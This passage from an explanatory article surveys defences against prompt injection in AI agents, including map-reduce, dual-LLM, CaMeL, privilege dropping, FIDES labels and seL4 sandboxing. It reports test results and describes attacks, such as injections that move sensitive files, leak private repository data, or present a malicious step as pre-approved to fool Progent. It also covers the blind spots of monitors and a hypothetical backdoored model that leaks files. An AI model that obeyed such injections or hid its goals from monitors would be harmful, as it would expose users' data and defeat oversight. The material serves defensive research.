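| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
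| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Change the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

Committing to a plan gives limited protection if the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only search and move commands. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. With map-reduce, a separate model would check each file and answer only whether it belongs in a certain folder, so a malicious file could affect only the answer about itself.

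These patterns work by making agents less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

### Dropping privileges

The rule that David C recommends, giving a model only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is reading, resembles one that Kenneth Biba described in 1977 for protecting data from improper changes. Narisetty and colleagues use Biba's model to compare defences for agents. In one version, a program that reads less trusted data falls to the trust level of that data:

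new level = min(current level, level of the text)

Suppose the user has level 2, a colleague level 1 and a stranger level 0, and a payment requires level 2. An agent that starts at level 2 falls to 1 when it reads the colleague's note and to 0 when it reads the stranger's email. It can no longer make a payment, even one the user requested, unless a trusted channel restores its level.

An assistant with a single model would therefore lose most of its useful tools soon after it starts reading email. The two-model pattern and CaMeL avoid this by applying the restriction only to the quarantined model. The privileged model keeps its tools because it doesn't read the email.

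The rule should also cover access to information. If a model has the user's private files in its context while it answers a stranger's email, it could leak them in the reply, even if strangers are normally allowed to request replies.

### Deployments and tests in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES gives every piece of content one label for whether it is trusted and another for whether it is private, and automatically carries these labels through tool calls.

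Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes an attack that such labels could stop. An attacker opens an issue in a public code repository asking for information from a private repository to be added as a comment. Software that tracks both labels can detect that an untrusted request is about to make private information public. This works only if the labels are correct, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES treats content as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

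The operating system can also enforce the limits. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran an agent on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and gave it access only to certain tools. The model, GPT-4o mini, still saw the full list of tools, so it could try to use any of them. On AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat tasks, attacks succeeded 6–7% of the time with the restriction and 46–49% without it. The attacks that still succeeded presumably needed only tools the agent was allowed to use.

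A simplified version of these defences may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate that applied CaMeL's main principle to the commands an agent runs in a shell, a text interface to the operating system. The gate did not clearly reduce attacks. Porting the full system was outside the study's scope, so the result doesn't show that CaMeL itself fails in a shell.

Few studies have tested attackers who design their injections around a particular software defence. Narisetty and colleagues tested such an attack on Progent, which uses a language model to write and update its rules. Their injection presented the attacker's action as a routine, already approved step so that the rule-writing model would permit it. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, Progent lowered the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the targeted attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. But Progent also lowered the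 share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The team acknowledges that the targeted attack may simply have been weak, since its mild wording may have made the agent less likely to obey.

### Why these designs do not reveal hidden computation

CaMeL's interpreter handles programs, values and tool calls. It has no access to the models' vectors, so it can't detect a number that a model computes across a row of dots or a judgement stored at a template token. It doesn't need to detect these to track untrusted data, because it tags the quarantined model's answer according to the model's input, however the model produced the answer.

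Monitoring an ordinary agent is harder, because the same model reads the email and writes the tool call. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a monitor with access only to tool inputs and outputs can't trace how hidden reasoning turned untrusted text into part of a trusted-looking call.

Restricting the quarantined model's answers also limits how much information its hidden computation can pass on. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among eight categories at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however much the model computed beforehand. Free text can carry far more, and even a restricted answer can still be wrong.

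CaMeL trusts the privileged model's program because that model has read only the user's request. This protects the program from injections in outside data, but not from a privileged model that has a hidden goal or a backdoor triggered by words in the request. If such a model wrote a program that leaked a file through a permitted email, the interpreter would run it. A person or another model could read the program first, but they could not tell from it why the privileged model chose that file.
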